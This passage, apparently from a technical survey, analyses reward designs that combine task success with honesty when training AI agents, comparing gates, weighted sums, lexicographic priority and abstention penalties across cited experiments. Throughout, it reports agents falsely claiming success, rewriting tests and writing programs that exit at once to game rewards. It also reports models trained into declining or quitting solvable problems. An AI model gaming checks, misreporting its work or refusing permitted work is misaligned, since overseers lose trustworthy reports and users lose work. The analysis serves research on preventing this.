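A gate can also run in the opposite direction, with honesty counting only when the task succeeds. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, propose a general rule called Trust-Anchored Gating that can run in either direction. The developer treats one reward as the anchor, A, and the other reward, B, counts only when the anchor is satisfied:

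$$\text{reward} = A \times \frac{1 + \lambda B}{1 + \lambda}$$

The positive number λ sets how much B matters. When both rewards are pass or fail, an attempt that passes both earns 1, one that passes only the anchor earns 1/(1 + λ), and any other earns 0.

If honesty is the anchor, an honest report of failure receives a reward of 1/(1 + λ), which is the same quantity as c. Setting λ to 1 gives a reward of 0.5, which is within the limits worked out above. Those limits correspond to a λ between about 0.59 and 2.

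If task success is the anchor, an honest report of failure earns nothing. A false claim that the judge wrongly accepts earns half a point at λ = 1 even when the honesty checker flags it, because the agent loses only the honesty bonus. The table compares the rules when errors are fully shared and admitted failures get a task score of 0.

| Rule | Honest success | False success claim | Candid admission |
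|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gate, T × H | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Gate with a fine of 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.12 | −0.06 |
| Honesty as anchor, λ = 1 (a payment of 0.5) | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Task success as anchor, λ = 1 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0 |

Li and colleagues choose the anchor by training on each reward alone for 300 steps and selecting the reward that changes the model least. They reason that a large change is a sign the model has found a shortcut. An agent trained only on honesty might learn to admit failure without trying, which would be a large change, so this procedure could select task success as the anchor. For honesty, it seems safer for the developer to choose the anchor directly.

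### What training with gated rewards has shown

Three groups have tested how gates behave in training, but none of them scored honest reporting, so their results apply to honesty only by analogy. Their secondary rewards were for brevity, speed, negative answers, resemblance to example solutions and search behaviour.

Li and colleagues began with a simplified model in which the agent can do nothing, pursue the main reward or pursue the secondary one. In a maths problem with a bonus for brevity, pursuing the secondary reward means giving a short guess, which always earns the bonus and is correct with probability η. Pursuing the main reward means working through the problem, which earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise, it earns only the main reward with probability ρ and neither reward the rest of the time.

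The first theorem covers every rule that treats the two rewards interchangeably and gives a higher score for earning one than for earning neither. If η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO's average update leads the model to the short guess from any starting point. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, for example, guessing is correct 10% of the time and working through the problem is correct 91% of the time, but an equal average of the two rewards gives the guess 0.55 and the worked solution about 0.51. The second theorem shows that under Trust-Anchored Gating with correctness as the anchor, training instead converges on working through the problem for any positive λ, provided that η is below 1 and ρ is above 0.

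The first theorem is not a direct argument against adding T and H. In the maths example, a longer solution usually loses the brevity bonus. But an agent that attempts a difficult repair and fails can still report the failure honestly, so it doesn't lose the honesty score by trying. The theorem is more relevant if ambitious work is harder to report accurately.

The team then trained two Qwen3 models on maths problems. One secondary reward went to responses under 200 tokens, and the other went to negative answers. Only about 5% of the problems had a negative correct answer, so the second reward simulated a flaw in the grader. The table gives the share of held-out problems for which at least one of four attempts was correct.

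| Training reward or method | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative | 4B, brevity | 4B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| Equal sum | 0.138 | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| Sum weighted 0.9 to 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.040 | 0.213 | 0.616 |
| Pays only if both are satisfied | 0.142 | 0.387 | 0.219 | 0.051 |
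| Lagrangian (constraint method) | 0.140 | 0.035 | 0.222 | 0.040 |
| PG-OT (optimal transport) | 0.151 | 0.032 | 0.203 | 0.040 |
| Dr. GRPO (no division by group spread) | 0.174 | 0.036 | 0.212 | 0.039 |
| MO-GRPO (rescales each reward separately) | 0.151 | 0.033 | 0.217 | 0.021 |
| Trust-Anchored Gating | 0.453 | 0.494 | 0.581 | 0.632 |

With the brevity bonus, most of the other methods trained the models to give bare answers of about nine tokens. Trust-Anchored Gating kept most of the accuracy of correctness-only training while shortening responses by 33% on the smaller model and 44% on the larger one. A weight of 0.1 on the secondary reward was safe in only one of the four settings, partly because GRPO's rescaling can cancel a weight.

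The row most relevant to an honesty gate is the rule that gives credit only if both rewards are satisfied. With pass-or-fail scores, this is the same as T × H, and it did badly in all four settings. Under the brevity bonus, a correct solution that ran too long scored zero, so the model probably scored higher with short guesses that were occasionally right. Trust-Anchored Gating gave those long, correct solutions half a point, which kept the model solving problems while it learned to be brief. By analogy, a gate meant to protect honesty should still give some credit for an honest report when the task fails.

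The same pattern appeared in programming. The secondary reward went to programs that finished within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could do. Trained on an equal sum of this reward and the correctness reward, the smaller model learned to write programs that exited immediately, and it solved none of the held-out problems. With Trust-Anchored Gating, it solved 33.5%, about the same as with the correctness reward alone.

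Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result for multiplication in *Right in the Right Way*. Their method, VARL, trains a second model, the discriminator, to tell example solutions from the first model's output. The first model's reward is its test result multiplied by the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the solution is one of the examples. They compared this product with a plain sum on two tasks.

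In bug fixing, it made little difference whether the two scores were added or multiplied. The discriminator gave higher scores to small edits like those people make, and the model learned to make them under either rule. In the other task, an arithmetic game called Countdown, the model could pass by rewriting the test file instead of solving the problem. A rewritten test still earned the point for passing when the scores were added, but multiplying them pushed the reward towards zero once the discriminator detected the cheating. Multiplying performed substantially better on this task.

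This resembles an honesty gate that detects a lie the task grader missed. Hacking fell to 1% with VARL, compared with more than 96% when the team trained on test results alone after having the model imitate the examples. VARL added both the discriminator and the multiplication, so this comparison doesn't separate their effects. VARL had two advantages that an honesty gate may lack. First, the team kept retraining the discriminator as the model changed, so its catch rate could recover when a new form of cheating spread. Second, the model was able to replace cheating with real solutions, and its true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. On a problem it could not solve, an honest failure would have earned zero.

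A summed reward can rise while an agent gets worse at its task, as happened with the search agent in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026). The 4-billion-parameter agent answered questions by searching a text collection. Its reward was a score for overlap with the correct answer, plus a bonus for using the retrieved text, minus penalties for excessive searches, repeated queries and badly formed tool calls. By step 1,000 the training reward had reached about 0.50, but exact-match accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Training collapsed at step 1,302, and collapsed again after Verma doubled the maximum response length.

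Verma multiplied the bonus and penalties by a factor that is zero for a wrong answer and rises to 0.73 for a fully correct one, so the agent could no longer raise its reward by behaving well while answering badly. In a later comparison, a version without this factor did worse but did not collapse, so the factor may explain only part of the difference. The absolute accuracy figures are also uncertain, because two evaluations of the same final agent, each using 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%.

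This gate would be the wrong way round for honesty, because it counts behavioural rewards only when the answer is correct. A wrong answer earns no bonus for good behaviour, but it also incurs no penalty for bad behaviour. If dishonesty were penalised this way, the agent would face no penalty for a false report when it had failed the task. Verma also warns that the behavioural rewards have no effect when almost every answer is wrong.

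## What happens when honesty always outranks task success?

Under lexicographic priority, no gain in the task-success score T can make up for even a small loss in the honesty score H, whereas a weighted sum lets the developer set how large a gain in T offsets a given loss of H.

One version of the rule ranks single responses by H and uses T only to break ties. The other ranks policies by their average H over many tasks and uses average T only to break ties. A policy is an agent's overall way of behaving, such as claiming success after every failed repair.

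In the running example, a policy of claiming success after failed repairs has an average H of 0.3 and a policy of admitting failure has 0.9, so admitting failure ranks higher however large the claim gain is. It would still rank higher if the checker caught only 11% of false claims, because its average would be 0.90 against 0.89 for claiming success. A weighted sum gives the same result once w is above the break-even weight. Comparing single responses is less reliable, because a lie that the checker misses can tie with an honest report on H and then rank higher on T.

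### What it means to rule out trade-offs

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, work out which preferences lead to this kind of priority. They start from four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed for choices between lotteries, meaning gambles with known probabilities:

- **Completeness:** of any two lotteries, at least one is as good as the other.
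- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences that satisfy all four axioms are equivalent to maximising the average of a single number. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that without the continuity axiom there is still something to maximise, but it may be a list of numbers compared in order.

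Strict priority for honesty violates continuity. Suppose an honest success is the best outcome, an admission of failure is second and a false claim of success is the worst. Continuity requires some gamble between the best and worst outcomes to be exactly as good as a certain admission. Under strict priority, no gamble meets this requirement, because any chance of a false claim, however small, makes the gamble worse than the admission, and without that chance the gamble is a guaranteed honest success, which is better.

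Shakerinava and colleagues extend Hausner's result to agents that act in several steps. They add an axiom of memorylessness, under which past events do not change preferences about the future, except that some events end the task. The value of an event e followed by a future τ then has the form

$$u(e \cdot \tau) = r(e) + \Gamma(e)\,u(\tau)$$

Here u and r are lists of numbers in order of priority. The matrix Γ serves as a discount factor, and its form keeps lower-priority numbers from affecting higher-priority ones. If there is only one unacceptable outcome, two numbers are enough. The first is the negative of that outcome's probability, and the second measures everything else.

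They also prove that, with suitable discounting, every finite problem of this kind has a policy that is best from every starting point and never chooses at random. Setting a minimum for one score and maximising the other does not guarantee this, because the best policy may have to choose at random.

The authors consider strict priority appropriate only when the objectives cannot be traded off. That condition is hard for honesty to meet, because any report can contain an accidental error. Suppose an agent that makes a serious attempt succeeds 90% of the time but makes a mistake in one in a thousand reports, while an agent that gives up at once always reports this accurately. Policy-level priority then favours giving up on every task. Likewise, the ambitious repair, whose twelve-claim report passes FaithDetector 76% of the time, loses to the cautious one, whose report passes 96% of the time,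 however much better the ambitious work is.

### Can a large weight do the same job?

The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no real-valued function represents lexicographic order when both scores are continuous. Suppose such a function exists. For each honesty level h, it must assign a higher value to a response with task success 1 than to one with task success 0, which leaves a gap between the two values. The gaps for different honesty levels cannot overlap, because every response at a higher level must rank above every response at a lower one. Each gap contains a rational number, so there must be at least as many rational numbers as honesty levels. This is impossible because the honesty levels between 0 and 1 are uncountable, while the rational numbers are countable.

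The problem disappears if the honesty scale has only a few levels. Suppose H can be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Moving up one level adds 0.25w to the weighted sum, and the T scores of two responses differ by at most 1. Any w above 4 therefore reproduces the order. At w = 4, a response with H = 0.75 and T = 0 ties with one that has H = 0.5 and T = 1.

*SPA* (Huang, Wang and Zhang, 2025) proves a similar result for a method that ranks honesty or harmlessness above helpfulness. Its bound on the primary score's weight is twice the largest possible secondary score, divided by the smallest gap between primary scores. On the five-level scale, the bound is 8, double what is needed, because it allows for negative secondary scores. For the whole-number ratings from 1 to 10 that the paper uses in practice, the bound is 20, but any weight above 9 is enough.

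No fixed weight on honesty can make it outrank task success for every pair of policies, because the difference in average honesty can be arbitrarily small. If one policy averages 0.900 on H and 0.2 on T, and another averages 0.899 and 0.9, the first has the higher weighted sum only if w, the weight on H, is above 700. Such small differences are also hard to measure. With a pass-or-fail checker, a developer would need about 7,500 checked reports from each policy for a gap between 0.90 and 0.89 to equal two standard errors.

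### How checker errors affect single comparisons

Suppose, for simplicity, that a false claim about the failed repair always gets a task score of 0.5 and an admission always gets 0.2. The honesty checker passes or flags each report independently, with a catch rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 10%. Comparing one false claim with one admission then has four possible results:

| Checker's verdicts | How often | Winner |
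|---|---|---|
| Flags only the false claim | 63% | Admission, on honesty |
| Passes both | 27% | False claim, on T |
| Flags both | 7% | False claim, on T |
| Flags only the admission | 3% | False claim, on honesty |

The false claim wins 37% of the time, even though honesty has absolute priority. In general, the admission wins only when the checker catches the lie and passes the honest report, so the false claim's share of wins is

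$$1 - d(1-f)$$

If the checker has a false alarm rate of 10% and catches 30% of false claims, a false claim beats an admission in 73% of comparisons. For admissions to win most comparisons at that false alarm rate, the checker has to catch more than about 56% of false claims.

The two versions of priority therefore give opposite results with the weaker checker. At a 30% catch rate, false claims have an average honesty score of 0.7 and admissions have 0.9, so policy-level priority favours admissions. Response-level priority favours false claims, which win nearly three out of four comparisons, because it records which response won but not by how much. A false claim usually wins by 0.3 points of T, and its losses are all by a full point of H, but each comparison counts equally.

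A weighted sum preserves the size of the differences between scores. At w = 2, it ranks every pair in this example the same way as response-level priority, but the average reward is 1.9 for the false claim and 2.0 for the admission. Training directly on those rewards would therefore favour admissions, even though training on the order alone would favour false claims.

Some training methods use only the order of the responses' scores. *GOPO* (2026) replaces the rewards in GRPO with their ranks within each group, because the size of a reward model's score is often unreliable. This lets a developer train on priority without choosing a weight. But if credit rises evenly with rank, false claims gain on average whenever they win more than half of their comparisons with admissions. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that ordinary GRPO also amounts to pairwise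 comparison when groups contain only two responses. In that case, once the honesty weight is large enough to fix the order, raising it further has no effect.

A finer honesty scale would produce fewer ties, but random error in the score would then decide comparisons between equally honest reports. Suppose one of two such reports describes a successful repair and the other a failed one. With the pass-or-fail checker, the report of the successful repair wins 91% of comparisons, losing only when the checker flags it and passes the other. If H is instead a continuous score with a little random error, the reports almost never tie, so the successful repair wins only about half the time and the agent has no reason to do the work well.

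### Tolerance bands

An obvious fix is to treat small differences in honesty as ties. Suppose any gap under 0.07 counts as a tie, and three attempts have these scores:

| Attempt | H | T |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.9 |

A and B are close enough to tie on honesty, so B wins on T. C beats B in the same way. But A and C are 0.10 apart on honesty, so A beats C. These preferences form a cycle, and no single reward can fit them, because C would need a higher reward than B, B a higher one than A, and A a higher one than C.

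The psychologist Amos Tversky described this rule in 1969 as a lexicographic semiorder, and showed that some people's choices between gambles cycled as it predicts. If a reward model is trained on each of the three pairs equally often, every attempt wins as often as it loses, so the best fit gives all three the same score. The model then learns nothing from these comparisons about either honesty or success.

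Rounding honesty to fixed levels avoids cycles, because each response has a single level and comparing levels is transitive. But a tiny difference in honesty can become decisive at a boundary between levels. If H is rounded to the nearest 0.25, then 0.87 becomes 0.75 and 0.88 becomes 1, and no difference in T can outweigh that step.

A developer could also measure the tolerance from the best available honesty score. Shakerinava and colleagues cite 2015 work by Kyle Wray and co-authors, who allowed some tolerance on each objective before moving to the next. With a tolerance of 0.07, the developer would find the highest H, 0.90, drop C because its H is more than 0.07 lower, and choose B because it has a higher T than A. This always produces a winner, but the winner depends on what else is available. Without A, the highest H would be 0.85, so C would be within the tolerance and would beat B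 on T.

In GRPO, the alternatives are the attempts the agent happens to sample. Adding one very honest attempt to the group could change which of the others gets the most credit.

### Turning two ratings into one preference label

Preference training has to reduce the two scores even further, to a single label. Three ways to choose the label are to compare weighted totals, compare honesty first, or keep only pairs in which one response scores higher on at least one measure and no lower on the other.

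Weighted totals have several precedents. For UltraFeedback, a 2023 dataset, GPT-4 rated responses separately for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Developers have often averaged the four ratings to pick a preferred response, which gives honesty a quarter of the weight. *BSO* (2026) describes two 2024 methods, C-DPO and CAN, that relabel pairs using a weighted total of a helpfulness reward and a safety score.

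*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives safety priority instead. If the preferred response in a pair is unsafe and the other is safe, the method reverses the label. If both are safe, it keeps the original preference. If both are unsafe, it discards the pair, as *Suan* (2026) explains. This is lexicographic priority with two safety levels, except that the method never ranks two unsafe responses. A developer could do the same with honesty by reversing any label that favours a report the checker has flagged over one it has passed.

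The next table applies these rules to pairs of failed repairs, where each pair has one false claim and one admission. The task scores are again fixed at 0.5 and 0.2, and the false alarm rate is 10%.

| Labelling rule | False claim preferred, 70% catch rate | False claim preferred, 30% catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted total, w below 0.3 | 100% | 100% |
| Weighted total, w above 0.3 | 37% | 73% |
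| Honesty first | 37% | 73% |
| Honesty first, without pairs where both are flagged | 32% | 72% |
| Only pairs where the scores don't conflict | 100% | 100% |

Once w passes 0.3, weighted totals give the same labels here as honesty-first comparisons, so increasing w further doesn't change them. The break-even weight of 1.5 for a 30% catch rate no longer applies. At that rate, no weight makes most labels favour the admission.

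If a reward model can recognise a false claim of success after a failed repair but cannot predict which of these claims the checker will catch, it learns the win rates in the table. When false claims win 37% of the time, it scores admissions of failure 0.53 higher, and when they win 73% of the time, it scores false claims 0.99 higher. A reward model that could also recognise the well-hidden lies would learn to score them separately from other false claims and give them high scores.

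Keeping only pairs without a conflict gives the worst result. The false claim always has the higher T, so every pair in which the admission scores higher on honesty contains a conflict. The filter removes all of these pairs, which are the only examples that could teach the model to prefer admissions, and all the remaining pairs favour the false claim.

The filter works much better if tests decide T and both repairs score 0. A pair then has a winner only when the checker flags one report and passes the other. At a 70% catch rate, the admission wins 63 of every 66 such pairs.

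With more honesty levels, weighted totals and honesty-first labels can rank responses differently at moderate weights. Suppose one response has honesty H = 0.75 and task success T = 0.9, and another has H = 1 and T = 0.2. The first has the higher plain sum, 1.65 to 1.2, but honesty-first labelling ranks the second higher.

SafeDPO can also add a margin that pushes the model to separate safe and unsafe responses more widely. This restores some information about size that the labels discard, although *BSO* notes that the margin is a heuristic that does not follow from the method's objective. In their presentation, Kim and colleagues report that SafeDPO reaches nearly 100% safety but makes the model more conservative. An agent trained this way on honesty might similarly become reluctant to claim success even when it has succeeded.

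### What the SPA experiments test

Huang and colleagues provide the closest test of honesty-first labels. In their method, a model writes several responses to a prompt, rates each from 1 to 10 for honesty and for helpfulness, and then writes an improved response. It keeps the prompt only if the improved response beats all the others on both ratings. The researchers then build preference pairs by comparing responses on honesty first and helpfulness second.

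The pairs follow lexicographic order, but the training loss weights each pair by the difference between the two responses' unweighted totals. Suppose one response scores 9 for honesty and 3 for helpfulness, and another scores 6 for both. Honesty-first labelling prefers the first, but both totals are 12, so the pair has a weight of zero. Differences in opposite directions offset each other, so the method puts most emphasis on pairs where the two scores agree. The filter also favours such pairs, since the improved response wins on both ratings in every pair that contains it.

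The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on prompts from HoneSet, which tests whether a model acknowledges its limits, such as having no access to live information. GPT-4o judged the responses, and the trained model's honesty score rose from 6.30 to 7.75 and its helpfulness score from 7.75 to 7.83. Training on the same pairs without the weighting gave 7.74 for honesty and 7.72 for helpfulness, so the cancellation seems to have done little harm to honesty. HoneSet does not include agents' reports on their own work.

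For harmlessness, the researchers also compared their method with labels based on weighted totals. The best weighted version, with a ratio of 9 to 1, matched their method on harmlessness at 9.90 but scored 6.17 on helpfulness, compared with 7.14 for their method. The improvement in helpfulness probably came from other parts of the method, such as the rewritten responses and the filtering, because on whole-number ratings from 1 to 10, a 9-to-1 weighting ranks responses almost exactly as strict priority does. The two rankings differ only when one response is one point more harmless and the other is nine points more helpful, which makes the weighted totals tie.

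### Priority in reinforcement learning

Some rewards described as lexicographic do not follow a lexicographic order. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a model to write research proposals. A judge checks each proposal against five primary requirements, such as feasibility, and four secondary ones, such as writing quality. The reward is the number of primary requirements met if the proposal meets at least four of them, and the number of all requirements met otherwise.

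Under this formula, a proposal that meets three primary requirements and all four secondary ones earns 7, while a proposal that meets all nine requirements earns 5. Meeting a fourth primary requirement can cut the reward from 7 to 4. The trained model still improved on the primary requirements, probably because few proposals met four or more of them. The untrained model's first drafts met about one primary requirement on average, so the formula mostly just added up the requirements met. Awarding five points for each primary requirement and one for each secondary requirement would have ranked proposals in the intended order.

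Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, take a different approach. Their method, PAPO, first calculates each response's credit separately for a primary and a secondary reward, relative to the rest of its group. If the two credits, $A_p$ and $A_s$, have the same sign, PAPO adds them, with a weight α on the secondary one. If they conflict, the combined credit is

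$$A_p\left[1 - \tanh\left(\frac{\alpha |A_s|}{|A_p|}\right)\right]$$

leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero. The term in brackets is always positive, so a conflicting secondary reward can shrink the primary credit but never reverse its sign. Yuan and colleagues prove that every response with positive primary credit therefore ranks above every response with negative primary credit. This is weaker than lexicographic priority, because the secondary reward can still reorder responses on the same side of zero.

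The difference matters for false claims of success. Suppose four failed repairs include two false claims and two admissions, and the checker catches one of the false claims and passes everything else. With honesty as the primary reward and α = 1, the credits are:

| Attempt | Honesty credit | Task credit | Combined | After subtracting the group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncaught false claim | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.58 | 1.37 |
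| Caught false claim | −1.73 | 1.00 | −0.83 | −1.03 |
| Each admission | 0.58 | −1.00 | 0.04 | −0.17 |

The admissions rank above the caught lie, as the proof guarantees. But their task credit nearly cancels their honesty credit, and subtracting the group average makes the result negative. Training would discourage both of the admissions and, on average, favour false claims. At α = 0.5, the admissions have the higher average credit, so the outcome still depends on a weight the developer has to choose. A plain sum of T and H, with w = 1, would also favour the admissions in this group, with an average reward of 1.2 against 1.0 for the false claims.

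PAPO did well when Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths, with correctness as the primary reward and staying under 8,000 tokens as the secondary one. Summing the two rewards under GRPO lowered average accuracy from 53.4% to 51.0%, while PAPO raised it to 59.9% and kept more answers within the limit. The primary reward came from comparing answers with known solutions, so these experiments had no equivalent of an undetected lie.

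In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, Jang, Campos and Qi (2026) train a specialist model for each objective or group of objectives instead of combining rewards. A student model then learns to imitate the specialists on its own responses. Each response goes to the specialist for the first objective it fails. In their maths experiments, a wrong answer goes to the correctness specialist, and only a correct, well-reasoned answer can go to the conciseness specialist. A second step removes parts of a specialist's correction that oppose higher-priority specialists.

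The table shows how much of the specialists' improvement each method kept in the experiment with two specialists. Zero means no improvement over the starting model, and 100% means the method matched the best specialist.

| Method | Accuracy | Reasoning quality | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | −458% | −154% | 356% |
| Weighted sum, 25 to 1 for correctness | −32% | −2% | 91% |
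| Gate on correctness | 70% | 40% | 49% |
| Jang and colleagues' method | 103% | 103% | 47% |

The accuracy figure for their method is imprecise, ranging from 89% to 120% across three training runs. With four specialists and five objectives, the method kept about 90% of the gains on the top two objectives but fell slightly below the starting model on the next two. Jang and colleagues warn that specialists late in the order may receive few responses, and they describe the method as a local heuristic that doesn't guarantee lexicographic optimality.

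If honesty came first in this system, a flagged report would go to the honesty specialist. An admission of failure would pass the honesty check but fail the task check, so it would go to the task specialist. That would be useful if the task specialist taught the student to complete the repair. But if it had learned from a judge that gives higher scores to claims of success, it might teach the student to replace the admission with a false claim, and only the second step would counteract this.

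## What do the rules reward when the agent is unsure whether it succeeded?

The agent in the running example knew that its repair had failed. Agents often don't know whether a repair worked, because the tests are incomplete or were never run. Let p be the probability that the repair works, given everything the agent has seen. When p is 0.6, either a claim of success or an admission of failure could be wrong, and the training rule determines which one earns more reward on average.

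### The belief above which a claim pays

The calculation needs scores for repairs that work as well as for repairs that fail. Suppose that a working repair gets T = 1 when the agent claims success, and that the claim is worth the same 0.3 as before, so a mistaken admission gets 0.7. Suppose also that the checker flags mistaken admissions as often as false claims, 70% of the time. Under a weighted sum, the average rewards are:

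| Report | Repair works (probability p) | Repair fails (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Claims success | 1 + 0.9w | 0.5 + 0.3w |
| Reports failure | 0.7 + 0.3w | 0.2 + 0.9w |

Averaged over the two outcomes, claiming success earns 0.3 + 0.6w(2p − 1) more than reporting failure. In terms of the claim gain and the checker's error rates, the difference is G + w(d − f)(2p − 1), so a claim pays when

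$$p > \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{w^*}{w}\right)$$

where w* = G/(d − f) is the break-even weight, here 0.5. The table adds the other two rules, assuming for the gate that the judge and the checker err independently.

| Rule | A claim of success pays when p is above |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum, w = 0.5 | 0 |
| Weighted sum, w = 1 | 0.25 |
| Weighted sum, w = 2 | 0.375 |
| Weighted sum, w = 5 | 0.45 |
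| Strict priority for average honesty | 0.50 |
| Honesty gate, T × H | 0.04 |

At w = 1, an agent with a 30% chance of having fixed the program still scores higher by claiming success. A larger w raises the threshold for claiming success towards one half but never past it, because the checker treats falsely claiming success and wrongly admitting failure as equally dishonest. If users want the agent to say "it works" only when that is at least 90% likely, the rule has to penalise false claims of success more heavily than mistaken admissions of failure.

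The honesty weight w also affects whether the agent checks if it succeeded. At w = 1 and p = 0.5, claiming success without testing earns 1.35 on average, while running a conclusive test and reporting the result earns 1.50. The gain from testing grows from 0.15 to 0.45 at w = 2, but it is zero at the break-even weight, because there the agent loses nothing by always claiming success.

### A penalty for wrong answers

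Question answering offers a simpler version of the problem. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ. Answering then earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is positive when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The threshold is 0.5 for λ = 1 and 0.9 for λ = 9, so the developer can put it anywhere.

C. K. Chow published the general rule in 1970, in a paper on recognition systems that may reject an input instead of classifying it. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states that a classifier that loses 1 for an error and c for declining should answer only when its most probable answer has a probability above 1 − c. Setting c = 1/(1 + λ) gives the threshold above. Chow assumed that the system knows the true probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites later work by Fumera and colleagues showing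 that the rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are badly wrong. A language model has to learn both the probability estimates and the threshold from its rewards.

### Experiments with "I don't know"

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (*Honesty over Accuracy*, 2025) trained models on these three rewards, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B for each value of λ on hard competition problems from the MATH dataset, then sampled 16 answers to each of 2,538 validation problems.

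| Penalty λ | Threshold | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong | Correct when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

Raising the penalty from zero to λ = 1 removed almost half of the wrong answers and reduced the share of correct ones by less than one percentage point. Raising it from 5 to 10 also roughly halved the wrong answers, but reduced the share of correct ones by 19 points. The team chose which training checkpoints to report using the same validation problems, so the figures may slightly overstate performance.

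The models also declined the right problems. The λ = 1 model usually declined 154 problems, and the model trained without a penalty was right on these only 33.6% of the time, below the 50% threshold for answering. The λ = 10 model usually declined 878 problems, and the unpenalised model was right on these 75.2% of the time, which is still too low to justify answering when the penalty for an error is ten points.

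The results were similar when the team trained Qwen3-1.7B, with penalties up to 20, on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Without a penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. At λ = 1, it solved 77.5% and declined 19.5%. At λ = 20, where the threshold is about 0.95, it learned to decline every puzzle. At λ = 10, it declined 97% of the easier puzzles 80 steps into training, but only about 10% by step 300. On medical exam questions, which the unpenalised model got right only half the time, the model trained with λ = 10 declined more than 99%.

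Telling a model about the penalty has much less effect than training on it. Mohamadi and colleagues gave eleven models of the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 generation an "I don't know" option and stated penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. None of the models declined any of the 1,273 questions in one medical set. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o declined 20.8% at the highest penalty and 4.9% when no penalty was stated. The researchers also trained one model on all the penalties at once, stating the current one in each prompt. Its rate of declining varied by only 8 percentage points across the penalties, compared with 34 points across the models trained separately on each penalty.

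*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the λ = 1 version of the reward for factual questions and also tried other rewards for declining. If a wrong answer earns −1 and declining earns r, answering has a higher expected reward than declining when p is above (1 + r)/2. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a question-answering benchmark, with the model able to consult retrieved documents.

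| Reward for declining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 (same as a wrong answer) | 0 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 (TruthRL) | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Declining became more common at every step, as the formula predicts. When declining scored the same as a wrong answer, the model almost never declined, though it sometimes had before training. Wei and colleagues trace this to GRPO groups in which every attempt is either wrong or "I don't know", because a two-level reward gives both the same score. The three-level reward gives "I don't know" positive credit in such a group and negative credit when another attempt is correct.

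### Declining to answer is not the same as admitting failure

These experiments show that models can learn roughly where the threshold lies, but they don't show that an agent will honestly report a failed task, because saying "I don't know" is different from admitting failure.

An agent that reports failure after doing the work gives up much less than a model that declines to answer a question. The model loses its chance of being right, but the agent's repair is already in the code, and the user still has it if it turns out to work. The agent can also reduce its uncertainty before reporting by running the program or reading the log, whereas a model answering from memory often has nothing further to check.

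Abstentions and reports of failure also need different graders. "I don't know" earns a fixed reward whatever the model knew, so a program can score it by matching the words. A report of failure describes events and can be wrong about whether the task failed, what the agent tried or why it stopped. Even the abstentions in the puzzle experiment came with explanations of why the model stopped. Mohamadi and colleagues sorted 44 of them and found that 59% cited time or effort, with phrases such as "This is taking too long", while 14% mentioned a contradiction in the reasoning. The reward did not depend on whether those explanations were true.

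A reward for declining can teach a model to stop early. On one puzzle that the unpenalised model solved every time, the λ = 10 model declined 72% of the time, and in one attempt it followed the same reasoning but gave up just before the solution. That model was penalised for wrong work, whereas a penalty for false reports leaves an agent that knows the outcome free to try, fail and say so. The distinction is less clear under basic GRPO, where rewarding an admission also reinforces the failed work before it.

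### Scoring a stated confidence

Instead of choosing between two reports, an agent could state how likely it is to have succeeded. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to do this for answers to questions. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), asks the model for an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. With C = 1 for a correct answer and C = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

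$$R = C - (q - C)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, which meteorologists have long used to grade forecasts. A correct answer given with confidence 0.9 earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and a wrong answer with the same confidence earns −0.81. A wrong answer with confidence 0.1 earns −0.01.

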